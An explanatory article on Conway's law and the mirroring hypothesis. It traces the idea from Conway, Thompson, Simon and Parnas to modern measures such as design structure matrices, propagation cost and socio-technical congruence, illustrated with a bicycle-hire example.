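# Conway's law and the mirroring hypothesis: how far systems copy the organizations that build them

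## What Conway's law and the mirroring hypothesis claim

Conway's law is the claim that an organization's designs copy its communication structure. If two teams rarely talk, the parts they build will have little to do with each other, and the division will be visible in the finished product. The computer scientist Melvin Conway published the idea in 1968. The mirroring hypothesis is a related claim that is easier to test. It holds that links between people correspond to dependencies between the parts of the system they build, whichever causes the other. Researchers in management, economics and engineering have studied it for several decades. Neither idea is limited to software, and researchers have looked for the pattern in cars, aircraft and whole industries.

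Suppose three teams build a city's bicycle-hire scheme. One designs the bicycles and the docks that lock them, another writes the phone app, and a third builds the billing system. The bicycles, docks, app and billing system are components. Two components have a technical dependency when a change to one may require a change to the other. For example, if the engineers change the message that releases a lock, the app has to send the new message to unlock a bicycle. An interface is the agreed way in which two components connect. Here, it consists of the message, its format and the dock's reply. The billing system depends on the app to report how long each ride lasted, but the billing programmers do not need to know how a lock works.

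There are many more dependencies within the first team's work. The catch on the dock has to fit the bicycle's frame, so a wider frame needs a wider catch, which may need a stronger motor. A group of components like this, with many dependencies inside it and few to components outside it, is a module. The architecture of the scheme is the division of its functions among components, together with the dependencies between those components.

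Organizational ties are the links that help people or teams coordinate. Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The Mirroring Hypothesis*, use three kinds: communication, a shared site and a shared employer. Early theorists mostly meant communication, but conversations are fleeting and hard to observe, so researchers often use a shared site as a proxy. A shared employer also matters because people under one management have someone who can settle their disputes quickly. If the hypothesis holds for the bicycle scheme, ties would be dense among the frame and dock engineers. The app's programmers would have fewer ties to those engineers and to the billing team, and the billing team would have almost none to the dock engineers.

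### Two independent origins

In 1967 Conway, who held a doctorate in mathematics, sent a paper to the *Harvard Business Review*. The editors rejected it, Conway later recalled, because he had not proved his thesis. *Datamation*, the major computing magazine of the time, printed it in April 1968. Conway was then managing research at Univac, the computer division of Sperry Rand.

In *How Do Committees Invent?*, Conway used "design" to mean any intellectual work that makes a useful whole out of diverse parts. Examples include specifying a weapon, programming a computer and drafting a recommendation on a social problem. An inquiry into an air crash also designs a system in this sense, because it produces a theory made of smaller theories about the aircraft's path, its radio traffic and the damage. Conway concluded that organizations that do such work are "constrained to produce designs which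 are copies of the communication structures" they have. The paper supports this with a short deductive argument and a handful of examples, but no measurements. Conway later attributed the paper's rejection to differing notions of proof. That seems fair to both sides, because the paper has the kind of proof a mathematician might sketch and almost nothing that a reader who wanted evidence from firms would accept.

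According to Bellotti (2020), the paper drew little response until it reached Fred Brooks, who had been asked in his exit interview at IBM why software projects are so much harder to manage than hardware projects. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) named the idea "Conway's Law" in a list of the documents a software manager should keep, observing that the organization chart becomes intertwined with the interface specification. Brooks also repeats Conway's warning that the first chart reflects the first design, which is almost surely not the right one, so an organization that wants to be free to change its design must be prepared to change itself. Programmers later kept the name but dropped most of the rest. The Jargon File's entry *Conway's Law* gives the common version, in which four groups working on a compiler (a program that translates other programs) will produce one that works in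 four passes.

James Thompson, a professor of business administration and of sociology at Indiana University, had meanwhile reached the same correspondence by starting from the technical system instead of the organization. He published first, in his 1967 book *Organizations in Action*, though only narrowly, given the date of Conway's manuscript. Colfer and Baldwin found no evidence that either man knew of the other.

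Thompson started from the task and distinguished three types of interdependence: pooled, sequential and reciprocal (listed in Kamps, 1999). Branches of a bank have pooled interdependence because they contribute to one firm without dealing much with each other. Stations on an assembly line have sequential interdependence because each needs the output of the one before. Interdependence is reciprocal when work passes back and forth and each side keeps adjusting to the other. This type takes the most effort to coordinate, since rules and schedules can't replace conversation. In Thompson's account, as set out in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019), organizations try to minimize the effort of coordination, so they first put reciprocally interdependent positions into a common local group. They deal with sequential interdependence next, and group people by similarity of work only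 where neither type is present. When reciprocal interdependence extends beyond a group, they join the groups concerned into a larger one. Repeating that step builds a hierarchy, which Thompson thought could also resolve conflicts, assuming that people quarrel in proportion to how much they depend on each other.

In the bicycle scheme, Thompson would put the frame and dock engineers in one workshop because the catch has to fit the frame, while Conway would expect the catch and the frame to work together because the engineers could talk to each other.

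### Simon's watchmakers and Parnas's hidden decisions

Both arguments assume that a complex system can be divided into mostly independent pieces. The economist and organization theorist Herbert Simon gave the best-known explanation of why this should be possible. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he told a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if the telephone rings, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

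Suppose there is one chance in a hundred of an interruption while either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch without interruption with probability 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 44 times in a million attempts. Hora must complete 111 subassemblies per watch, but he finishes each without interruption with probability 0.99 to the power of 10, or about nine times in ten. Tempus loses around 100 parts' worth of work per interruption, and Hora loses around five. Simon multiplied the ratios of these figures and estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. This estimate is rough because it counts five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, even though successful attempts take ten. Correcting this lowers the ratio to about 2,000. Simon concluded that complex things built from stable intermediate parts have time to come into existence, while others mostly do not.

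The parts of such a system are rarely fully independent, and Simon called the usual case "nearly decomposable". He pictured a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, and the partitions between cubicles inside a room insulate badly. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach the same temperature after a few hours, though the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it responds only to their overall state. Simon applied this directly to organizations, where departmental boundaries act much like the walls. He drew those boundaries by who interacts with whom, and remarked that the formal hierarchy exists only on paper.

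Simon described a property that systems tend to have, and David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon, asked how to produce it on purpose. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), Parnas divided a small indexing program into modules in two ways. The program reads a set of lines, such as titles, and makes new versions of each by repeatedly moving its first word to the end. It then prints all the versions in alphabetical order, so that a reader can look up a title under any of its words. The conventional division follows the order of processing, with separate modules to read, shift, sort and print the lines, and another to run these in turn. In Parnas's alternative, one module only stores lines. The other modules call it to get, say, the third character of a line's second word, without depending on how the lines are stored in memory.

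Parnas then listed decisions that a programmer might later want to reverse and worked out which modules each change would affect. A new input format would require changes to one module under either division. A new way of packing characters into memory would require changes to every module under the conventional division, but only to the storage module under the alternative. The alternative division uses information hiding, which means designing a module so that others can use it without knowing the decisions made inside it.

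The two divisions matter for mirroring because they change what each group of builders has to know. Under the conventional division, the groups have to work out the shared table formats jointly, which is a large part of the job. Under the alternative, they agree only on the names of some functions and what each one takes as input, so they can start working separately much sooner. When each module hides its decisions, the builders of different modules have little to discuss. Parnas even allowed that the two versions might be identical once assembled, because he defined a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". He reasoned about a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two and did not measure how much real teams talked, but his reasoning is easy to check, and later work on mirroring relies on it heavily.

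### Correspondence, cause and performance

People who cite Conway's law often run three claims together, and evidence for one of them may do very little for the others.

The descriptive claim is that organizations and designs correspond. Colfer and Baldwin, who reviewed 142 empirical studies, say that in a complex technical system, organizational ties are more likely where dependencies are present or dense, and are likely to be absent where dependencies are absent or sparse. They limit the claim to complex systems because people can understand a simple one as a whole. A researcher can test it by collecting data on dependencies and ties separately and looking for a correlation. If the dock engineers met the app's programmers every week and their components shared an interface, that would support the claim, but it would not show which caused the other.

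Conway's law proper is the causal claim that the organization shapes the design. Thompson held that the influence runs the other way, from the design to the organization, and the mirroring hypothesis is compatible with either direction or both at once. Colfer and Baldwin attribute some of the disagreement to professional habit. Management scholars tend to treat technical dependencies as fixed and the organization as the thing to adjust, while engineers tend to see a design they can change and an organization that somebody higher up has already fixed. People can change both, though it takes effort. Conway's own account is also less one-directional than his slogan. He noted that nobody can assign design work to groups without a preliminary notion of the system, so a team structure that matches the finished product may partly reflect somebody's early sketch. To tell the directions apart, researchers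 need a case in which the organization varies while the task stays the same, or at least a record of whether the organization or the design changed first.

The normative claim is that mirrored systems perform well and unmirrored ones badly. Conway came close to it at the end of his paper, where he recommended that managers organize a design effort according to the need for communication. This claim does not follow from the other two. A firm whose organization perfectly matches its current architecture may, because of that match, miss a better architecture that a rival has found. Researchers can test the normative claim only if Conway's law has exceptions. If every organization produced a copy of itself, there would be no unmirrored systems to compare with the mirrored ones.

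### Functional and organizational boundaries

A functional boundary lies where there are few technical dependencies, regardless of who builds the system. An organizational boundary lies where one team's or firm's responsibility ends, even if many dependencies cross it.

A boundary can be both organizational and functional. In the bicycle scheme, the boundary between the docks and the billing system separates two teams, and also two components that barely depend on each other. If the city hires one company to make the bicycles and another to make the docks, the boundary between the companies is only organizational. It falls between the frame and the catch, where the dependencies are densest, so every change to the frame needs a negotiation between the two firms. When a single programmer writes two well-separated modules, the boundary between them is only functional.

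The two kinds are hard to tell apart when they coincide, because if Conway was right, an organizational boundary can cause the sparse dependencies that make it look functional. Perhaps docks and billing have little to do with each other by nature. Or perhaps riders should get an automatic refund when a lock jams, which would require the docks to report faults to billing, and no such link exists because the two teams never met. The finished system looks the same in either case.

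Some researchers have proposed building advanced AI as many AI services. Each service would be an AI system that a developer offers for a limited task or range of tasks, and that users or other systems can call. Would the boundaries between these services follow real separations of function, or only the boundaries between the teams and firms that develop them?

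## How communication between designers limits the design

Conway divided a design effort into five stages. The designers first learn the limits that the sponsor and the outside world place on the system and on their own work. They then choose an initial concept of the system, delegate its parts to groups, coordinate the groups, and consolidate the partial designs into one. This process eliminates some designs that might have served the sponsor well.

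A project's stated limits openly rule out some designs. If a city wants every rented bicycle returned to a dock, nobody will design a scheme in which riders leave bicycles on the sidewalk. The designers' first concept rules out more, and they choose it when they know least. Once they picture the scheme as docks, an app and a billing system, they hire dock engineers, app programmers and billing programmers. A scheme in which the bicycle locks itself and charges the rider's card would need different groups.

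Conway put most weight on delegation. Each time delegation narrows someone's scope, it also narrows the range of designs the organization can effectively pursue, because some designs require coordination between groups that may have no way to coordinate. He concluded that no design group is "both organized and unbiased". Coordination takes time from each group's own work, so the groups have a reason to do little of it. When they consolidate their work, they can combine only the parts they have made. They could still start again with a better concept, but Conway thought they rarely would, because giving up a design is painful and expensive and makes the whole effort look uncertain.

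Conway had learned some of this from writing a compiler. In an on-stage interview for API360 (2016), he recalled that when the first specification of the programming language COBOL came out in 1959, computer manufacturers thought of a compiler as something like a payroll system, which copies data from tape to tape in several phases. His university's machine had a card reader, a card punch and room for a couple of thousand characters, so he spent several years working out how a compiler could read the program only once. He concluded that many designs can meet the same requirement, and that organizing to build one of them rules out others that nobody has thought of yet. He saw a harsher version of this in the Air Force in 1962 and 1963, where conflict-of-interest rules barred the team at each stage of a procurement from designing for the next stage, so the software designers had to accept hardware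 they would not have chosen.

### From interfaces to communication paths

The paper's central argument is that two components designed by different groups can work together directly only if the groups have a communication path between them. The components need an interface that their designers have agreed on, and designers reach agreement only by communicating. If the same people designed both components, no such path is needed.

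These two premises lead to Conway's law only if communication paths are harder to change than designs. Both premises could also be true in an organization where people start talking whenever their components need an interface, but then the design would shape the organization, as Thompson held. If the dock engineers could phone the billing programmers whenever a design called for it, the lack of an existing path would not rule out any designs. Conway therefore said that an organization stamps its image on its designs to the extent that its communication structure is not completely flexible. He expected large organizations to be the least flexible.

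### Why "copy" claims too much

Conway drew both the system and the organization as graphs, meaning sets of points with lines between some of them. In the system's graph, the points are components and the lines are interfaces. In the organization's graph, the points are groups and the lines are communication paths. Let $f$ be the rule that takes each component to the group that designed it. Conway called this rule a homomorphism, which means that it preserves the lines:

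$$(x,y) \in E_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=f(y) \;\text{ or }\; (f(x),f(y)) \in E_O$$

Here $E_S$ is the set of interfaces and $E_O$ is the set of communication paths. In words, if two components share an interface, either one group designed both or a communication path connects the two groups that designed them.

The bicycle scheme has four components but three teams, because the hardware team designs both the bicycles and the docks. Suppose the hardware team talks to the app team and the app team talks to the billing team, but the hardware and billing teams never talk to each other.

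| Components | Teams responsible | Interface possible? | Interface in the scheme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles and docks | Hardware | Yes | Yes |
| Docks and app | Hardware, app | Yes | Yes |
| Bicycles and app | Hardware, app | Yes | No |
| App and billing | App, billing | Yes | Yes |
| Docks and billing | Hardware, billing | No | No |
| Bicycles and billing | Hardware, billing | No | No |

Each of the six pairs could have an interface or not, which gives 2^6, or 64, possible designs. The missing path rules out two of the interfaces, leaving 2^4, or 16, designs. One of the two is the direct link that would let a jammed dock trigger a refund. The teams could still send the fault report through the app, but the finished system would then contain a detour because of the missing path.

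If the hardware and billing teams start to talk, all 64 designs become possible again, including the 16 that were possible before. The two premises don't require anyone to use a communication path. For example, the bicycles and the app have no interface even though their teams talk. Only six of the 16 designs have at least one interface for every path between teams, which is the least one would expect of a copy of the organization. The other ten are less connected than the organization, and one of them has no interfaces at all.

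The argument so far shows that communication limits designs, but not that systems copy organizations. Copying also requires the converse, which Conway asserted. He wrote that if two components have no interface, their designers had nothing to negotiate, and therefore there is no path between them. If both claims held and each component had its own group, the graphs of the system and the organization would be identical. If one group designed several components, the organization would look like the system with those components merged. But Conway conceded in a footnote that the second claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation, or may rest on the observation that groups almost never compromise their own designs for another group unless they must. Neither is a strong justification, since people also talk because they share an office or used to work together.

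Conway later settled for the weaker claim, calling the relationship "a constraint and no more" in private correspondence quoted in *Conway's Law Doesn't Apply to Rigid Designs* (Verraes, 2022). Verraes, a software consultant, was explaining why software can stay the same after a firm reorganizes its teams. A new communication path makes a new interface possible, but somebody still has to rebuild the software, and that can be very hard when its parts already depend heavily on each other.

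### A mathematical revision

The formula above includes a correction to Conway's mathematics. Under the usual definition for simple graphs, in which no line runs from a point to itself, a homomorphism must map linked points to two different linked points. The hardware team would then break the law by designing both the bicycles and the docks, and so would a lone programmer whose program has two connected modules. Matsutani, Ohmori and colleagues (2024), in *Conway's Law, Revised from a Mathematical Viewpoint*, therefore use a "weakened homomorphism", which allows linked components to go to the same team. Their claim that Conway's model forbade communication inside a group seems unfair, because he described the groups behind an interface as "not necessarily distinct". They also point out that the two definitions agree if every team's point has a line to itself, so the correction changes the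 notation more than the idea.

The weaker definition also works at different levels of detail. Conway wanted his law to hold whether one draws an airplane as a few large subsystems or as many small ones. Zooming out merges linked parts into one, which the strict definition forbids. For organizations with more internal structure, Matsutani and colleagues compare connected pieces of the two graphs instead of single points. One component can then belong to several linked teams, and an interface can belong to a team whose whole job is to manage it. Suppose a security office passes on every message between the hardware and app teams. Because the two teams never talk directly, a plain homomorphism would rule out an interface between the docks and the app, although in practice the office could relay the teams' agreement.

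They also place a graph of tasks between the system and the organization. Managers first bundle components into tasks and then give the tasks to teams. The teams have less to discuss when the bundling leaves few links between tasks. If the system that a sponsor wants does not fit the organization, they expect the organization to build a version with parts or links missing, such as a bicycle scheme without refunds.

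This flexibility makes the revised law always true. It requires only that a weakened homomorphism from the system to the organization exist, and mapping every component to a single team satisfies the definition. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge such trivial maps. For the law to rule anything out, the map has to record who actually designed what, as Conway's did. The revision also doesn't change the case for Conway's premises, since whether designers have to talk in order to agree is a question about people.

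### Five people and five phases

In Conway's best-known example, a contract research organization had eight people to write compilers for two languages, COBOL and ALGOL. After estimating the difficulty and time, it assigned five people to COBOL and three to ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three, with each phase processing the program and passing its result to the next.

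An anecdote can show that such a match happens but not how often, and Conway presumably chose this one because it fitted his argument. He did not name the organization or say who wrote which phase. The organization also made its estimates before it assigned staff, so if COBOL was the harder language, it may have needed both more people and more phases, without either number causing the other.

Writing a compiler does seem to have been harder for COBOL than for ALGOL. *The COBOL Compiler for the Siemens 3003* (Brinch Hansen and House, 1966) describes a compiler written at Regnecentralen, a computing firm in Copenhagen. It filled 39,000 words of memory, while an earlier ALGOL compiler filled 5,800 longer words. Measured in bits, the COBOL compiler was almost four times as large. Brinch Hansen and House blamed COBOL's complicated structure for the size.

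Their compiler had ten passes, or phases, and eight people designed, programmed and tested them. The computer's main memory held only 8,000 words, so the compiler had to enter it in pieces. Brinch Hansen and House also considered it important, for a group sharing the work, that programmers could write and test each pass as a separate program. Haines's *Serial compilation and the 1401 FORTRAN compiler* describes an IBM compiler divided into 63 phases, averaging 150 instructions each, again because of limited memory. Haines thanks three colleagues for their help.

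This is consistent with Conway's inference, under which one person can build any number of phases, but it counts against the popular version, in which the number of groups determines the number of passes.

Conway gave a better example in passing. He noted that the great advances in compiler design came when small university teams, and later independent software houses, entered a field that manufacturers had dominated. The task stayed roughly the same while the organizations changed, so this example comes closer to isolating the effect of organization. But the newcomers could also learn from the manufacturers' mistakes, and Conway himself had belonged to one of the university teams.

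### Why large systems disintegrate

Conway also used his law to explain why large systems tend to lose their coherence during development. He had in mind the big military information systems of the previous dozen years. He thought this happened in three steps, of which managers could control the first two. The third followed from the homomorphism between the system's structure and the structure of the organization designing it.

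The trouble starts when a project takes on too many people. When a system becomes almost too complex for its initial designer to understand, the designer can struggle to simplify it or delegate parts of it to others. Managers push for delegating. A manager who misses a deadline with money left over looks incompetent, and one whose prestige depends on the size of the budget has a reason to hire anyway. Conway described the same incentive in the choice of a contractor. If a small new firm with an appealing and cheap proposal fails, people will blame the manager who picked it, but if an established firm fails, they will conclude that the problem was hard. Conway told API360 that Air Force officials set a project's budget at the beginning, and that the budget determined the size of the organization.

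Communication breaks down as the number of designers grows. Among $n$ people there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs who could talk, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. If every pair talked, little time would be left for design work, so managers restrict communication. In a strict hierarchy, everyone except the person at the top has one superior, so a hundred people have only 99 direct paths, or 2% of the possible pairs.

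When communication between designers breaks down, the design reflects the breakdown. Conway therefore objected to treating two people working for a year and a hundred people working for a week as equal resources. The two groups could not have the same structure, so they would not design similar systems. He expected two well-chosen people to design the better system.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion follows only if the lost 98% of communication paths include some that the design required. In what Simon calls a nearly decomposable system, most pairs of designers have little to discuss, so a hierarchy that follows the system's divisions could keep most of the paths that matter. Conway would reply that managers base the hierarchy on the first concept of the system, which is usually wrong. Design options are lost when the work is divided without keeping the paths between designers.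 A newcomer who can talk to everybody rules out nothing, so Colyer goes too far in *How Do Committees Invent? and Ironies of Automation* by concluding that every person added to a project reduces its design options.

### Agreement without conversation

Conway later reproduced on his website a strict version of his premise, taken from Wikipedia, in which two software modules cannot interface correctly unless the people who designed and implemented them communicate. This is false if communication means direct talk. The Copenhagen COBOL compiler had to accept programs by people its builders would never meet, and the two groups had the official COBOL report of 1961 in common.

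The report was an imperfect substitute for conversation. Brinch Hansen and House say its vagueness was their major problem in writing the compiler. When a document is vague, readers have to guess what it means or find the people who wrote it, whereas in conversation they could ask. Documentation replaces conversation best when it is precise and the interface is unlikely to change. In some projects, people can also coordinate by looking at what others have done to the shared product.

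Reverse engineering needs even less cooperation. In a message that Chuck (2025) quoted on a mailing list about old computers, Van Snyder reports that he reconstructed two versions of the 63-phase compiler from working tapes. One of the original programmers later found listings he thought he had lost. Anyone who understands a component this well can build another to fit it without speaking to its designers. But the designers haven't agreed to keep the component unchanged, so if it is still in use, they may alter it and break the connection.

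Conway's argument assumes that two parts of a system can work together only if their designers have communicated. If communication means that designers deal with each other, this premise can be tested, and it has exceptions, since designers sometimes work from standards, manuals or even old tapes instead. Counting those as communication would make the premise true almost by definition. But a published standard connects its writers to everyone who reads it, so an organization's structure would then hardly limit its designs. In the narrower sense, the premise still seems right about most new design work, where nobody has yet written down what the other designers need to know.

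The other premise concerns interfaces, but components can depend on each other without an interface. Suppose the bicycle app and the billing system run on the same server. A large billing job could use up the memory and freeze the app, even though the two teams never agreed on how to share memory or knew that they needed to.

Sometimes designers build an interface but miss part of what it requires. Softpanorama's *Conway law* cites NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft lost in 1999 because one team used US customary units and another used metric units for a key operation. This fits Conway's inference, since the interface couldn't work without an agreement on units. It also shows that a communication path isn't enough, because even if the two teams talked often, somebody still had to notice that the units needed discussing.

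## How mirroring is measured

Researchers usually compare dependencies and ties using a design structure matrix, a square table that lists the same components or tasks down the side and across the top. A mark in a cell means that the item in that row depends on the item in that column.

Colfer and Baldwin give an example with three tasks, in which Task 2 depends on Task 1 and there are no other dependencies.

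| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | – | | |
| Task 2 | X | – | |
| Task 3 | | | – |

They then give Task 1 to Alice, Task 2 to Bob and Task 3 to Carol, and draw a second table of the same size for organizational ties. Each person's initial goes on the diagonal, and "ab" marks a tie between Alice and Bob.

| | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | A | | |
| Bob | ab | B | |
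| Carol | | | C |

The mirroring hypothesis predicts that the two tables have marks in the same cells away from the diagonal, as they do here. Suppose instead that Bob has never met Alice but shares an office with Carol. This creates two mismatches. Bob's task depends on Alice's although they have no tie, and Bob has a tie to Carol although their tasks are unrelated. The missing tie is more worrying, because Alice could change something without Bob finding out. The extra tie may do no harm, but it still counts against the hypothesis, which predicts few ties where there are few dependencies.

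Real systems can have thousands of components, and almost all the cells in their dependency matrices are empty. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, compared pairs of programs that do similar jobs and found that dependencies filled between 0.1% and 1.9% of the cells in each program's matrix. Two matrices this sparse agree on almost every cell by chance: if each had marks in a random 1% of its cells, they would agree on about 98% of cells, nearly all of them empty.

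Researchers therefore need to know how much agreement chance would produce. In *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence*, Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues (2021) studied 25 open-source projects in three-month windows. Among pairs of developers who had changed the same file or two dependent files, they counted how many had communicated and how many had not. They then rewired each network at random, keeping each developer's and each file's number of links, and counted again. In the great majority of windows, chance was very unlikely to have produced the real counts.

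### Propagation cost

A design structure matrix shows only direct dependencies, but a change can spread through a chain of them. MacCormack and colleagues illustrate this with six components. A depends on B and C, B depends on D, C depends on E, and E depends on F. A change to F may therefore require a change to E, then to C, and then to A.

Let $M$ be the matrix for this system, with a 1 for each of the five direct dependencies and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying $M$ by itself finds the dependencies that run through one other component:

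$$(M^2)_{ij} = \sum_k M_{ik}M_{kj}$$

A term in this sum is 1 only if $i$ depends on $k$ and $k$ depends on $j$. $M^2$ has three 1s, because A depends on D through B, A depends on E through C, and C depends on F through E. $M^3$ has a single 1, for the path from A to F, and $M^4$ is empty. MacCormack and colleagues also include $M^0$, which has 1s only on the diagonal, so that every component counts as reaching itself. The sum of all these is the visibility matrix:

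| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Propagation cost is the share of filled cells, here 15 of 36, or 41.7%. (If more than one path connects two components, the sum in their cell is larger than 1, but the cell still counts once.) Each column shows which components a change to one component could reach. A change to F could reach four of the six, counting F itself, while a change to A could reach only A. On average across the six columns, a change could reach 2.5 components, or 41.7% of the system.

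Two systems with the same number of direct dependencies can have very different propagation costs, because the measure depends on how the dependencies connect. If the six components form a chain, in which each depends on the next, there are still five direct dependencies, but 21 cells are filled and the propagation cost is 58.3%. If five components instead depend only on the sixth, no change can travel more than one step, so only 11 cells are filled and the propagation cost is 30.6%.

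Adding one dependency can raise the propagation cost sharply or leave it unchanged, depending on which components it connects. If the last component in the chain comes to depend on the first, the chain becomes a loop, a change to any component could reach all the others, and the propagation cost rises from 58.3% to 100%. If the first component comes to depend directly on the third, the propagation cost stays the same, because the first already depended on the third through the second.

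Real programs differ in the same way. MacCormack and colleagues compared XNU, the core of Apple's Mac operating system, with a version of Linux of about the same size. Direct dependencies filled 0.7% of the cells for XNU and 0.6% for Linux, but the propagation costs were about 25% for XNU and 7% for Linux. Indirect dependencies are hard to see without this kind of calculation. The commercial managers the researchers worked with almost always believed that their designs were highly modular, but the boxes these managers drew on whiteboards rarely matched the code.

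Propagation cost tends to stay level or fall as a program grows, so a fair comparison needs programs of similar size. The measure also counts each component as reaching itself, which inflates the score of a very small system. Six components with no dependencies would score 16.7%.

A more serious limit is that propagation cost counts changes that could spread, whether or not they do. Geipel and Schweitzer (2012), in *The Link between Dependency and Cochange*, found that changes in Java programs do spread along paths of dependency. But about half of all dependencies never took part in a joint change, and a small percentage of them accounted for the vast majority of joint changes. They concluded that dependencies alone are an unreliable guide to how easily a program can evolve. This matters for mirroring because two teams have little reason to keep talking about a dependency that never causes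 any work.

### Socio-technical congruence

Propagation cost describes a product but not the people who built it, so researchers who use it have to compare products from different organizations. Socio-technical congruence relates the product to the people within a single project by measuring what share of the coordination required by technical dependencies actually takes place.

*Identification of coordination requirements* (2006) introduced a way to work out from a project's archives who must coordinate with whom. Cataldo and Herbsleb (2013), in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, applied it at two companies. They started with two tables. The task assignment matrix, $T_A$, has a row for each person and a column for each file, with a mark where that person changed that file. The task dependency matrix, $T_D$, records how many times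 each pair of files changed together in earlier work. The coordination requirements are then

$$C_R = T_A \, T_D \, T_A^{\top}$$

where $T_A^{\top}$ is $T_A$ with its rows and columns swapped. The multiplication goes from a person to a file, from that file to the files that change with it, and from those files to the people who work on them. If the cell for two people is not zero, their work is interdependent. Congruence compares these cells with a table of actual coordination, $C_A$:

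$$\text{congruence} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } C_R \neq 0 \text{ and } C_A \neq 0}{\text{number of pairs with } C_R \neq 0}$$

Suppose Dan joins Alice, Bob and Carol, and the four of them now work on three files of the bicycle-hire software, called locks, rides and billing. Alice changes locks, Bob changes rides, Carol changes both rides and billing, and Dan changes billing. In earlier work, locks changed four times, rides five times and billing twice. Locks and rides changed together on three of those occasions, and billing always changed alone. With people and files in that order, the calculation is

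$$
\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&1&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix}4&3&0\\3&5&0\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix}4&3&3&0\\3&5&5&0\\3&5&7&2\\0&0&2&2\end{pmatrix}
$$

The diagonal doesn't count, since nobody has to coordinate with themselves. Four of the six pairs need to coordinate: Alice and Bob, Alice and Carol, Bob and Carol, and Carol and Dan. Suppose the chat logs show that Alice talked to Bob, Bob talked to Carol, and Alice talked to Dan. Two of the four required pairs coordinated, so congruence is 50%.

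Alice's conversation with Dan didn't affect the result, because congruence counts missing ties but not extra ones. An organization where everybody talks to everybody else scores 100% whatever it builds. High congruence therefore shows that people coordinated where they needed to, but it doesn't show that ties are few where dependencies are few, which the mirroring hypothesis also predicts.

The formula also gives every required pair equal weight, although Bob and Carol's cell contains a 5 and Carol and Dan's only a 2. *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence* criticizes the original measure for ignoring how much communication a pair needs and how often they talk. Later versions added weights. Mauerer and colleagues left them out because one pair may debate something trivial for weeks while another settles a serious problem in a short exchange.

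The result also depends on what counts as coordination. Cataldo and Herbsleb calculated four kinds of congruence for one of their projects, a data-storage system with 114 developers. The first counted two developers as coordinating if they belonged to the same team, the second if they worked at the same site, the third if both had commented on the same change request, and the fourth if they had discussed the request in a chat channel. In the bicycle example, congruence is 50% when measured by chat logs but would be 100% when measured by team membership if all four people were in one team.

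Coordination requirements change quickly as well. In the storage project, each developer had an average of 27.2 coordination requirements a month, of which 2.9 were new since the month before. In the other project, which made software for cars, 5.3 of 25.8 were new. A researcher who compares one year's organization chart with one version of the code could easily miss these changes.

### What the records leave out

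MacCormack and colleagues identified dependencies between files by function calls, which are instructions in one file that run code in another. A tool can extract these calls from any program's code in the same way, even if nobody kept a history of its changes. But files can also depend on each other without calls between them, for example when they use the same limited memory or when both are written for distances in miles.

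Files that change together can reveal some of these hidden dependencies. Cataldo and Herbsleb used joint changes because their earlier work had found that these predicted coordination needs much better than links in the code's syntax did. This method needs a consistent change history, which a new system lacks. It can also create false links, for example when a programmer saves a day's unrelated work as one change.

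Inferring technical dependencies from files that change together can also exaggerate mirroring. People tend to change files that belong to their own team, so a team's files may change together partly because the same people work on them. The measured dependencies would then already reflect some of the organization's structure, which would contribute to any correlation between the two.

Developers can also declare dependencies themselves. In OpenStack, a large open-source cloud computing project, they can tag a change as depending on another. *An ML-based Approach to Predicting Software Change Dependencies* (2025) reports that they often add these tags only during review or after a build has failed. The tags therefore probably leave out dependencies that nobody has noticed yet.

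Records of communication have larger gaps. Mauerer and colleagues used mailing lists and issue trackers, assuming that most communication in open-source projects goes through official channels. That is reasonable for volunteers who rarely meet, but much less so for a firm whose engineers sit together. The car-software company in Cataldo and Herbsleb's study did not permit instant messaging, so there were no chat logs to examine. Its distributed engineers mostly used telephone calls and email. *Improving Software Engineering Team Communication Through Stronger Social Networks* (2025) counted student teams' replies in public channels of the messaging service Slack. That count would have missed private messages and anything the students said to each other in class.

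An organization looks less congruent than it is when conversations are missing from the data or when people coordinate without conversation. *Identifying Coordination Problems in Software Development* (Amrit, van Hillegersberg and Kumar, 2012) describes an earlier study that found little relation between congruence and successful software builds in most cases. The study's explanation was that developers at different sites coordinated by means other than direct communication. In their own study of a software company, Amrit and colleagues added interviews to the data from its bug tracker and version control system. Interviews can explain why a tie seems to be missing, but they take too long to repeat across hundreds of projects.

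Reporting lines are easier to find, since most firms have an organization chart. The chart shows who could easily coordinate, but not who does. Two people on the same team may barely speak, and two engineers in different departments may have lunch together every day.

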